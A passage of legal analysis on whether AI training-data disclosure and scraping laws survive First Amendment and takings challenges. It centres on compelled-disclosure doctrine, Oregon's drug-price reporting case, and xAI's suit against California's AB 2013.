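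An AI statute falls somewhere between these cases. The Sample Act binds only AI developers, so it is not general as the law of promises is. If it covered only the three or four largest, it would look even more like the ink tax. But the Court was suspicious of the ink tax because of the press's special position, and it has allowed different treatment when a special characteristic of the business justifies it. A state can argue that AI developers have such a characteristic because they are the companies that copy billions of pages of text to train models. States also write special rules for banks and slaughterhouses, and people don't take those rules as a sign of hostility to speech.

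### The data-collection interest in the TikTok case

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025), TikTok challenged a federal law that would ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, sold it. The law regulated who owned TikTok, not the videos on it. The US Supreme Court recited the *Arcara* test, under which a rule about non-expressive activity gets First Amendment review if it falls disproportionately on people engaged in protected activity. It acknowledged that it had never given a clear framework for deciding when that happens, and assumed without deciding that review was due. Justice Sotomayor thought precedent left no doubt that it was.

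The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent. The government's first justification was preventing China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million American users, a reason the Court called "decidedly content agnostic".

That is awkward for Bambauer, who regards a law meant to stop someone from learning something as a law about speech. Her theory can be reconciled with the case, because this law was meant to stop a foreign government, which has no First Amendment rights abroad. Still, when the Court listed the activities that TikTok and its users said the law burdened, it mentioned moderating and creating videos, associating with a publisher and receiving ideas, but not collecting data.

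Another part of the decision is closer to AI training. The law also barred TikTok, once sold, from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. Creators who post on TikTok objected that a concern about data could not justify a rule about an algorithm. The Court disagreed, partly because ByteDance used Americans' data to train the algorithm. An interest in controlling data therefore supported a restriction on the system trained on that data.

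States should be careful about relying on this precedent. The Court ruled a week after hearing argument and stressed that its holding was narrow. It observed that many companies collect and analyse data, and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. It also deferred to Congress on national security, and a state protecting consumers cannot expect the same deference.

### Whether an oversight duty would fail

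Under intermediate scrutiny, the state is more likely to win. In *TikTok* the Court allowed Congress to act on reasonable predictions about what China might do. The challengers had proposed disclosure requirements as a milder alternative to a ban. Companies that fight restrictions often propose this, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure is itself too heavy a burden. California defends AB 2013 in the language of intermediate scrutiny. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

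A developer's best reply is that the information is not very useful. If a summary is too vague for an illustrator to learn anything about a particular drawing, the state has imposed a burden for little benefit. The state can answer that researchers and buyers also use summaries, and that courts do not demand a perfect fit.

A limit on gathering would probably fail under strict scrutiny. California's children's law also barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. Nelson found that this rule probably violated the First Amendment, because it depended on what the platform told users and the state could have promoted voluntary filters instead. But he applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that set minors' accounts to private by default, and left it in force. A limit on gathering is more likely to resemble the privacy rule, unless the state chooses which subjects or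 viewpoints a company may collect data on.

### A ban on collecting from sites that opt out

The gathering theory fits duty (d) of the Sample Act best because that duty stops the gathering itself, so no one has to argue about indirect effects.

The developer would point out that anyone with a browser can read these pages, and that search engines and marketing firms could still copy them, yet the state forbids one class of company to copy them for one purpose. That restriction seems similar to Vermont's law in *Sorrell*.

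The state would answer that website owners make the choice. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order a mailer to stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. It mattered that the householder decided, not an official. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit upheld the national Do Not Call registry on similar grounds. Those laws protected people at home from unwanted messages, and a news site that has published an article publicly has a weaker claim to be left alone. But the comparison helps show that duty (d) is content-neutral, because it applies in the same way whatever a site publishes.

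Deciding whom duty (d) should bind is difficult. If it covers only AI developers, they will cite *Minneapolis Star*. If it covers everyone who scrapes, the law is more general but also stops the researchers in *Sandvig* and the nonprofits that X sued for collecting posts to study hate speech. These groups have much stronger First Amendment claims than a chatbot company does, and a challenger attacking the whole law could use those claims against it. An exemption for research and journalism would help, though each exemption gives developers another reason to argue that the state is choosing among speakers.

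The legislature's purpose would probably matter more than any of this. If the purpose were to protect a site's servers or its owner's chance to charge for the work, which has nothing to do with suppressing ideas, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold duty (d). But a legislative finding that chatbots repeat the wrong opinions would count against the duty roughly as Vermont's legislative findings counted against its prescription law.

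Federal copyright law may be the bigger danger to duty (d). A developer could argue that it overrides the duty, as Judge Alsup thought it overrode X's terms of service, because the duty lets every website owner forbid copying.

### Why disclosure cases take a different route

A company needs almost none of this argument to object to publishing information. Meatpackers could bring a First Amendment challenge to country-of-origin labels because the labels were speech, even though slaughtering cattle is not. Similarly, if a state makes xAI write a description of its data and post it online, the company can object to having to write it. That objection doesn't depend on whether scraping is speech or whether Grok's answers are anyone's speech.

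The litigation over California's children's law shows that the two claims are separate. Besides restricting feeds, the statute required platforms to disclose every year how many minors used their services. In 2024 Davila refused to block the feed restrictions because NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds were expressive. In the same decision he blocked the disclosure requirement as compelled speech, and California did not appeal that part.

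xAI's challenge to AB 2013 also concerns a duty to publish, so its First Amendment claim can succeed without any court deciding whether scraping is speech.

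## When a company can be made to disclose facts

American companies must disclose many facts they would rather keep private. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Lucy Koh (2025) notes, among other examples, that public companies must explain executive pay to the Securities and Exchange Commission and that medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration when patients are harmed. The First Amendment applies to such rules, and many would probably be struck down if courts applied strict scrutiny to all of them. Courts have mostly avoided this by applying a more lenient test to rules that require disclosure of commercial facts, but they disagree about which facts qualify.

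### An advertising ban and a lawyer's small print

During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. After the shortage ended, it kept the ban to save energy, and a utility called Central Hudson sued. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck the ban down and set out the *Central Hudson* test. A judge first asks whether the commercial speech is misleading or concerns something unlawful. If so, the First Amendment does not protect it. Otherwise, the government must show the substantial interest, direct advancement and close fit described earlier. The Court later explained that the fit only has to be reasonable.

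New York's advertising ban failed because it was too broad. Saving energy was a good reason to restrict advertising, which does raise demand, but the ban also covered advertisements for heat pumps and other devices that might have cut electricity use.

Five years later the Court considered a rule that required advertisers to disclose information. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had run newspaper advertisements offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him, partly because he had not mentioned that losing clients might still have to pay court costs, which are separate from fees.

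The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out. Ohio could require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of Zauderer's services because the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. The Court did not require a survey showing that the advertisement had confused people, because most readers would not know the difference between fees and costs.

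The two tests therefore differ mainly in how much a government has to prove, but it can lose even under the easier one. San Francisco required a health warning to fill 20 per cent of any advertisement for sugary drinks. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and blocked the rule as unduly burdensome, because the evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

### How a true statement can be controversial

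California passed a law in 2015 about centres that offer pregnancy services, many of them run by opponents of abortion. Licensed clinics had to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and giving a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to say that the state had not licensed them.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against both notices. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice for licensed clinics because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because those services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have run its own advertising campaign. Thomas did not decide whether *Zauderer* covered the other notice, because it would have failed either way. That notice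 would have required a billboard reading "Choose Life" to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

The clinic notice was accurate. Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent that people argue about abortion, but nobody disputed that the state offered these services. After *NIFLA*, "uncontroversial" must therefore mean more than accurate, but Thomas did not say what else it requires. If any fact on a divisive subject counts as controversial, a state could hardly require a company to disclose anything about wages, guns or drug prices.

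The Ninth Circuit has read "controversial" more narrowly. In 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure. It reasoned that the shops, unlike the clinics in *NIFLA*, did not have to take a side in a heated political dispute that went against their own mission. But in 2023 it ruled against a California cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators who had studied the chemical disagreed with the warning. In that court, a disclosure requirement is at risk if experts dispute the disclosure or if it makes a company promote its opponents' cause.

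### How far *Zauderer* reaches

Courts and lawyers also disagree about when *Zauderer* applies at all. The broadest view is that it covers any factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a product, whether or not anyone has been misled. The full D.C. Circuit took this position in 2014 in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, holding that government interests other than preventing deception can also justify a disclosure. The Ninth Circuit agrees.

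Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, voted to uphold the meat labels for a different reason. He read *Zauderer* as applying the *Central Hudson* test to disclosures, so the government still needed a substantial interest. He did not think consumers' wish to know something was enough, because that would justify any disclosure law. He accepted the labels because of their long history and value to American producers.

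Kavanaugh's worry came from a 1996 Second Circuit case. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, although federal regulators had found no significant difference in the milk. The state defended the requirement by citing public curiosity, and the court ruled for the dairy companies. Kavanaugh would uphold familiar kinds of labels but require a better reason than transparency for new ones.

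The narrowest view limits *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements. xAI's lawyers Murphy, Xi, Pallaki and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, noting that the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* outside that setting. The Court has applied it only once since, to bankruptcy lawyers whose advertisements promised debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy, and declined to apply it when mushroom growers objected to paying for their industry's advertising.

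Their argument is weaker when they cite a 2015 ruling on "conflict minerals", in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that required companies to say that products had not been found to be free of minerals that fund war in central Africa. That court confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels, a looser limit, and had upheld the meat labels a year earlier. Thomas also wrote in *NIFLA* that the Court was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. The xAI brief acknowledges only the part of that passage about health and safety warnings.

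Suppose a court had to judge duty (a) of the Sample Act, which makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. On the most generous view, California-style summaries would probably pass if they had to contain only facts. Under Kavanaugh's approach, the state would have to show how the summaries benefit buyers or the public. xAI argues that *Zauderer* does not apply because no advertisement needs correcting, and that the *Central Hudson* test does not apply either because it was designed for restrictions on speech that a business has chosen to make. If xAI is right on both points, the court would apply strict scrutiny.

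### Two California reports that asked for opinions

California lost two disclosure cases in the Ninth Circuit in 2024. The same three judges heard both on the same day, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned Assembly Bill 587, which required large social media companies to send the state attorney general reports on how they moderate posts. A company had to say whether its rules defined certain categories, including hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. If they did, it had to explain them and count the posts it had flagged. The attorney general then published the reports.

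A trial judge refused to block the law, and the Ninth Circuit reversed him on the category reports. Smith accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech. But the reports required a company to describe its rules in the state's terms, and so reveal its opinion about whether hate speech or misinformation needs policing. Smith noted that the company would face criticism whatever it reported. A platform that did not define a category could say so, but some readers would take that as indifference to racism.

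*NetChoice v. Bonta* here refers to the children's data case described earlier, in which the Ninth Circuit set aside a ruling, and not to the later dispute about personalised feeds. California had also required online businesses to prepare a report before launching any service that children were likely to use. The business had to identify how its handling of data might cause "material detriment to children" and plan how to reduce the risk.

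The law did not say what counted as harmful, so each business had to decide for itself. Smith wrote that this turned companies into "censors for the State". The reports had little to do with any sale, so they were not commercial speech, and the requirement failed strict scrutiny. California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging parents to use filters.

The children's reports were opinions in an ordinary sense, because predicting harm requires a forecast and a view of what is bad for a child. The ruling in *X Corp.* is harder to defend, since whether a company's rules define hate speech and how many posts it flagged are matters of record. The court still treated these factual questions as demands for opinions, because the state had picked the most divisive subjects and asked companies to take a position on each.

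### Oregon asks why drug prices rose

Oregon's 2018 drug-price law tested how far that reasoning went. Manufacturers must report on any drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply and rose in price by 10 per cent or more in the previous year. The report covers list prices, generic alternatives, revenue, profit, the costs of making and marketing the drug, and the ten highest prices paid for it abroad. It must also give the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The state agency's regulation requires a narrative of every major reason for the increase, financial or otherwise.

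The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosing them. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, and the agency had published none of them.

PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, sued. The trial judge classified the reports as commercial speech but thought drug pricing was too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead and struck the requirement down because Oregon had no data showing that the reports would lower prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed him, two to one, in *Stolfi*.

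Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In doubtful cases they also ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These questions come from a 1983 case about a contraceptive maker's pamphlets. Companies do not file compulsory reports to attract customers, and Koh, writing for the majority, admitted that the questions suit such reports badly.

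Koh treated the definition as a starting point and looked at what the reports contained, which was economic information for buyers about particular drugs on sale. One of those buyers was Oregon, which in 2022 spent more than $1.3 billion on drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programmes. Koh reasoned that a drug's distribution cost means nothing apart from the sale of the drug, while people argue about what hate speech is whether or not they use X.

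She saw no problem with the question about reasons either, because a company could report, "as a matter of historical fact", what it had considered when it set a price, without defending the price. At oral argument the state said that a short list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough.

Koh then found that the law passed the *Central Hudson* test, so she did not need to decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. Drug buyers bargain with sellers who know far more than they do, and Oregon wanted to narrow that gap. The state did not have to prove that prices would fall, because it had never claimed that the reports alone would lower them. Common sense was enough to show that publishing information leaves buyers better informed.

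### The dissent

Judge Carlos Bea had no quarrel with publishing list prices, revenue or foreign prices. He objected to making companies explain themselves. A person buying a Ford pickup truck does not expect the dealer to reveal Ford's forecasts of tariffs or its estimate of what rivals will charge. If a drug maker raised a price because it expected tariffs to hurt its competitors, Oregon's law would force it to say so. Bea thought the reports conveyed opinions about how companies should price drugs, and he would have applied strict scrutiny as in *X Corp.*

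Bea's comparison of the two laws is persuasive. California's law also required historical facts, and a platform could answer "not applicable", while Oregon's required reasons. Drug prices are not obviously less political than content moderation. Bea cited a 2024 Gallup poll in which 47 per cent of respondents ranked the cost of drugs among the most important issues for their vote.

His approach also has a drawback. Charities must file a public tax form listing their revenue, best-paid employees and achievements. None of this proposes a sale, so Koh thought that presuming strict scrutiny for non-commercial reports would put even that requirement in doubt.

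For reports to government agencies, Koh would have preferred to apply strict scrutiny only if the report demands a political or ideological statement. She found support in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), where the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached the charity. The Court added that the state could collect the same figures and publish them itself. But Koh's preference is dicta, because Oregon won under the ordinary rules, and Bea argued that it contradicts *NetChoice*.

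PhRMA asked for a rehearing and lost by the same margin in October, according to the Ninth Circuit's order in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The case reached the Supreme Court in February 2026 as *PhRMA v. O'Day*, named for Oregon's new agency director. PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* raises two questions. The first is whether a reporting requirement gets only intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, as long as it aims to correct "product-specific" gaps in information. The second is whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect the Constitution's ban on uncompensated takings to protect their trade secrets.

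The first question describes the ruling more broadly than Koh did. She denied creating a new test and said that her analysis depended on the facts. But PhRMA has a strong argument against the justification she accepted. Every disclosure law gives information to people who lacked it, so if informing them is a good enough goal, intermediate scrutiny no longer rules out any disclosure law. Koh answered that Oregon was seeking fairer bargaining, not just satisfying curiosity. This distinction is easier to see in a market where the state spends a billion dollars than in one where people try a chatbot for free.

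xAI filed its supporting brief on 26 March, as an outsider to the drug industry. Murphy and colleagues claimed a First Amendment right to stay silent about how the company collects and uses training data, since rivals would profit from knowing. They blamed *Stolfi* for the trial court's refusal to block AB 2013 that month. They also warned that the ruling would let states demand almost anything that interests consumers, and gave as examples how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. The second example is weak, because bankers' hours are some distance from the terms on which the bank sells anything.

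More broadly, they argued that silence deserves as much protection as speech. If Oregon had forbidden drug makers to explain their prices, they wrote, the Ninth Circuit would surely have applied strict scrutiny. They quoted *Riley* in support, but the passage concerns "fully protected expression", and the parties dispute whether facts about products belong in that category. In *Zauderer*, however, the Court saw an important difference between making an advertiser say more and stopping him from speaking.

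Oregon at first declined to answer the petition. The Supreme Court asked for a response four days after xAI's filing, according to the docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). The state then argued that the ruling covers only pricing information about a physical product in a heavily regulated industry, according to PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026). PhRMA replied that the AB 2013 decision had already disproved this, since AI is neither a physical product nor a heavily regulated business.

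On 22 June the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law*, says the justices make such requests in about a dozen cases a term, and takes this one as a sign that they are considering the case seriously. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, sides with the drug makers. The request does not commit the Court to hearing the case, and the government has no fixed deadline for its brief. Unless the Court steps in, *Stolfi* binds later Ninth Circuit panels, including the one considering xAI's appeal.

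### A working test

For now, a state writing a disclosure law in the Ninth Circuit should check what kind of answer each question requires, because the same law can contain both legally safe and legally risky questions. The table gives examples for an AI developer.

| Question to the developer | What the answer requires | Closest decision |
|---|---|---|
| When did you collect the data, and how much is there? | Facts from the developer's records | Oregon's list prices, which even Bea accepted |
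| Why did you choose these sources? | Reasons for a business decision | Oregon's price factors, upheld two to one |
| How much of the data is misinformation? | A judgement on a divisive subject | *X Corp.*, blocked |
| What harm could the data do to children? | A forecast and a moral judgement | *NetChoice*, blocked |

A small change in wording can move a question from one row to another. "Did you use copyrighted books?" asks mainly for a fact, but "Did you infringe anyone's copyright?" asks for a legal conclusion that judges dispute.

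The state should also tie each question to something the developer sells. A summary of Grok's training data can help a customer decide whether to use Grok. An experimental model that is never released has no customers, so a court would find it harder to call a summary of its data commercial speech. The same goes for answers to questions about the company's general policies.

Confidentiality gives a state only limited help in defending a disclosure duty. Courts applied strict scrutiny to the children's reports in *NetChoice*, which were confidential, but not to Oregon's, which were largely public. Confidentiality can make a duty less burdensome, which helps when a court considers fit, but it does not turn an opinion into a fact. If the state wants the public to have the information, *Riley* suggests that it should collect and publish the facts itself, which is less restrictive than duty (a).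 However, California's attorney general was already publishing companies' reports on hate speech, and that did not save the reporting requirement.

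## Training-data provenance laws and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose information they can find in their own records, the kind of requirement the Ninth Circuit is least likely to strike down. xAI has challenged the law anyway, claiming a right to stay silent about its data.

### What AB 2013 asks for

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. Popular AI notes that it contains no exemption for small companies, free products or open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers must post their documentation before releasing a system or materially updating one. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022, so xAI must post a summary for the first Grok as well as the latest.

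The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. Developers of other systems must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering twelve topics listed by the legislature. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the group blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the list from the court's order.

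| | Topic | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names or categories |
| 2 | How the data serves the system's purpose | An explanation |
| 3 | Number of data points | A range or estimate |
| 4 | Types of data points | A description |
| 5 | Copyright, trademark or patent protection, or public-domain status | Mostly yes or no |
| 6 | Purchase or licensing | Yes or no |
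| 7 | Personal information | Yes or no |
| 8 | Aggregate consumer information | Yes or no |
| 9 | Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Yes or no, with an explanation |
| 10 | Period of collection | Dates |
| 11 | First use in development | Dates |
| 12 | Use of synthetic data | Yes or no |

Developers must state a purpose only under topics 2 and 9. Copyright protects most writing on the web automatically, so nearly every large developer can safely answer yes to topic 5 with little legal analysis. None of the twelve topics covers whether the data is biased.

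The statute does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, and the topics the summary must cover are "not limited to" the twelve listed. LawAI, a legal research institute, reported in its commentary on the case that the Attorney General had issued no guidance. The law has no penalty of its own. The state would probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

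Developers have meanwhile interpreted the standard for themselves. OpenAI's page lists public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's page also names broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Described this broadly, the two companies' sources look much alike.

### Neighbouring disclosure laws

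Other AI transparency laws ask for different things, and a ruling on AB 2013 would not affect them all equally.

| Law | Who must publish | What they publish | Covers training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of public generative AI, whatever their size | Summary of datasets | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models trained with the most computing power | Report on each new model; the largest companies also publish a plan for catastrophic risks | No |
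| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | The largest developers | Plan for severe risks | No |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (proposed in Congress) | Developers of widely used models | Facts chosen by the Federal Trade Commission | Yes |
| European Union's AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content on an official form | Yes |

SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets. LawAI points out that AB 2013 has no such exception, which helps explain why xAI chose to challenge it. SB 53 could still be vulnerable on speech grounds. A company must describe how it judges whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and that calls for forecasts, as did the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice*. Part of the required plan also covers models used only internally, which are hard to connect to any sale. The state's best answer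 is that SB 53 makes a company publish its own policy in its own words, whereas California made social media companies describe theirs in categories the state had picked.

The European summary is more specific than anything California developers have posted. Under the form the European Commission published in July 2025, a provider must describe its public, licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, it must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken from them, though smaller companies can list fewer. The duty applies to models released since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

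European law protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but it does not presume, as American law does, that compelled speech must survive strict scrutiny. Courts instead ask whether a burden is proportionate to its purpose. When Amazon objected to publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements, it relied mainly on the confidentiality of business information. In March 2024 the Vice-President of the EU's Court of Justice refused to suspend the requirement while the case continued.

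The European rule could also weaken a trade-secret argument in California, because a developer that has published a list of domains for a model in Europe can't easily claim that the same list is secret.

### The right xAI claims

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 in the federal trial court for the Central District of California. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted its own brief disclosure as a precaution. In January it asked Judge Jesus Bernal for a preliminary injunction.

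xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes trade secrets without payment, and that it is too vague. The speech claim starts from *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, the cases about fundraisers, pregnancy centres and hate-speech reports. In each, a court treated a duty to say particular things as content-based and applied strict scrutiny or something close to it. xAI argues that AB 2013 likewise makes it deliver a message it would rather not.

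xAI's argument barely relies on a right to gather data. The company describes how it acquires datasets only as background, and its First Amendment complaint is about having to describe them. xAI doesn't cite the remarks in *Sorrell* suggesting that information is speech, or the holding in *Moody* that compiling other people's speech is expressive. A right to gather data would help xAI little here, because AB 2013 adds no limits on what developers may collect.

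### Whether disclosing inputs steers outputs

xAI does use *Sorrell* and *Moody*, but to attack California's motives. It likens California's purpose to the legislative findings that counted against Vermont in *Sorrell*, and cites *Moody* for the rule that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. xAI's version can be set out in four steps:

1. A model's answers depend on its training data.
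2. California wants the public to identify biased data.
3. Developers will drop sources that might attract criticism.
4. Models will therefore give answers closer to what California prefers.

If this is right, a rule about documentation is an indirect way of controlling what Grok says.

Bernal rejected xAI's argument. The phrase xAI relied on most, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from the California Labor Federation, which had lobbied for the bill. He found nothing in the statute that suggested a plan to regulate or censor models. He wrote that people may use the summaries to avoid a model they think is politically slanted, and are entitled to do so, but that there are many other reasons to read them. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data.

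His answer about the source of the quotation is incomplete, because xAI also cited a Senate staff analysis, part of the official record, which said that transparency would help "identify and mitigate biases". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, quotes the same analysis as evidence of the state's interests. The group replies that bias here is a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will mispredict weekends, and a diagnostic system trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones.

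The third step also proves less than xAI needs. Food companies changed many recipes after federal rules made them list trans fats, but that did not turn the labeling rules into a restriction on baking. xAI would answer that food isn't speech. Few judges would treat a state law requiring newspapers to publish a summary of the sources their reporters consult as equivalent to an ingredient list. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit blocked a Maryland law that made newspapers' websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried, partly because it intruded on the press. Whether Grok is more like a newspaper or a food product depends on the unsettled legal status of AI output, which makes xAI's argument stronger than Bernal's brief treatment of it suggests.

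xAI's argument from the exemptions is weaker. The company claims that by exempting aviation and security systems, California decided that some ideas are important enough to keep secret. But those exemptions depend on what a system is for, and a developer gets the aviation exemption regardless of its views. The Ninth Circuit read the exceptions in Oregon's recording law in much the same way.

### Trade secrets as property

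The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Court has not taken another trade-secret case of this kind since, though it still cites *Monsanto* with approval.

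Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides to register them for sale. Federal law later allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and to use it when considering competitors' products. The Court found that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew the new rules by then and registered its products anyway.

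xAI released the first Grok in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before the governor signed AB 2013 that September. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew what California would require. Under *Monsanto*'s reasoning, xAI has a stronger claim for the older models, although even before the law was signed California had never made AI developers a specific promise like the one Monsanto received. xAI relies instead on general state and federal trade secret laws.

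xAI's more ambitious theory would make the timing irrelevant. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for a few hours a day, because it had taken away the right to keep people out. xAI argues that secrecy does for information what a fence does for a field. If a court agreed, it would not need to weigh the company's losses and expectations against the public benefit, as courts ordinarily do.

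xAI argues that naming its data sources would help its competitors. Many developers train on court websites, for example, but one that also finds useful legal material somewhere less obvious may build a better legal assistant. If it has to name that source, its competitors can get the same material. xAI makes the same argument about disclosing the size of its datasets and how it cleans them.

The closest precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which concerned a Massachusetts law requiring cigarette companies to report each brand's ingredients so that the state could publish them. The First Circuit held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets. The ruling is awkward for California because Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology defends AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. The group points out that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients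 when they argued about trade secrets at the February hearing.

Both sides can use the comparison to food labels because labels vary in detail. A soft-drink can lists "natural flavors" without revealing the recipe, and "public internet data" reveals about as little about a training set. AB 2013 would seriously threaten trade secrets only if the state demanded much more than developers have already posted, and so far it hasn't.

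Bernal did not rule out the claim, but he found it too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), an account in the marketing trade press, reports that xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. According to the same account, xAI did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI would lose its secrets if it described them in a public filing, but courts routinely let companies file such details under seal.

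The remedy is also a problem, because someone whose property the government takes can normally sue for money, and courts seldom block the programme. xAI argues that only an injunction would be adequate because California has provided no way to compensate it.

### The order of 4 March 2026

California had first argued that xAI could not sue because nobody had threatened it with enforcement. Bernal disagreed, because xAI had disclosed a little and plainly meant to disclose no more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

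On the speech claim, Bernal first distinguished AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information directly to the public, from the Oregon law in *Stolfi*, which requires drug companies to report to an agency. He read *Stolfi* to mean that a direct disclosure duty gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He then found that the required summaries probably were commercial speech because they tell potential users about the model.

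He was inclined to think that the summaries would satisfy *Zauderer*, the easier of the two tests for commercial speech. But the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising, so he applied the other, *Central Hudson*. He attributed the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, which is odd because xAI's motion never cites the case and the test favours the state. Lawfare observes that he reviewed the law more closely than courts have traditionally reviewed regulatory disclosure laws.

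Under *Central Hudson*, the parties disputed whether the disclosures would be useful to consumers. xAI argued that customers care how a model performs, which its published "model cards" already describe, and that only competitors would study a list of datasets. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Still, evidence might later show that they are of little help, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood, and denied the injunction.

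That conclusion gives xAI an argument on appeal. Bernal wrote that the state must show its law passes the *Central Hudson* test, yet he ruled against xAI because there was too little information to decide. In its 2004 ruling on the online pornography law, the Supreme Court held that the government bears the burden of proof at the preliminary stage too. If that approach applies here, the lack of evidence in the record should count against California. The state's best response is that courts can rely on ordinary judgement where evidence is missing, as in the Oregon drug-price case.

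The vagueness claim fared worse. xAI said it couldn't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, or what "dataset" meant. Bernal noted that the company had used the word throughout its complaint without difficulty. He left other questions for later, including whether the law covers only training data or everything used in development, which xAI says is much larger.

### The appeal and the November argument

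xAI appealed, and in May it told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Bernal paused the case in his own court. The disclosure duty stays in force in the meantime.

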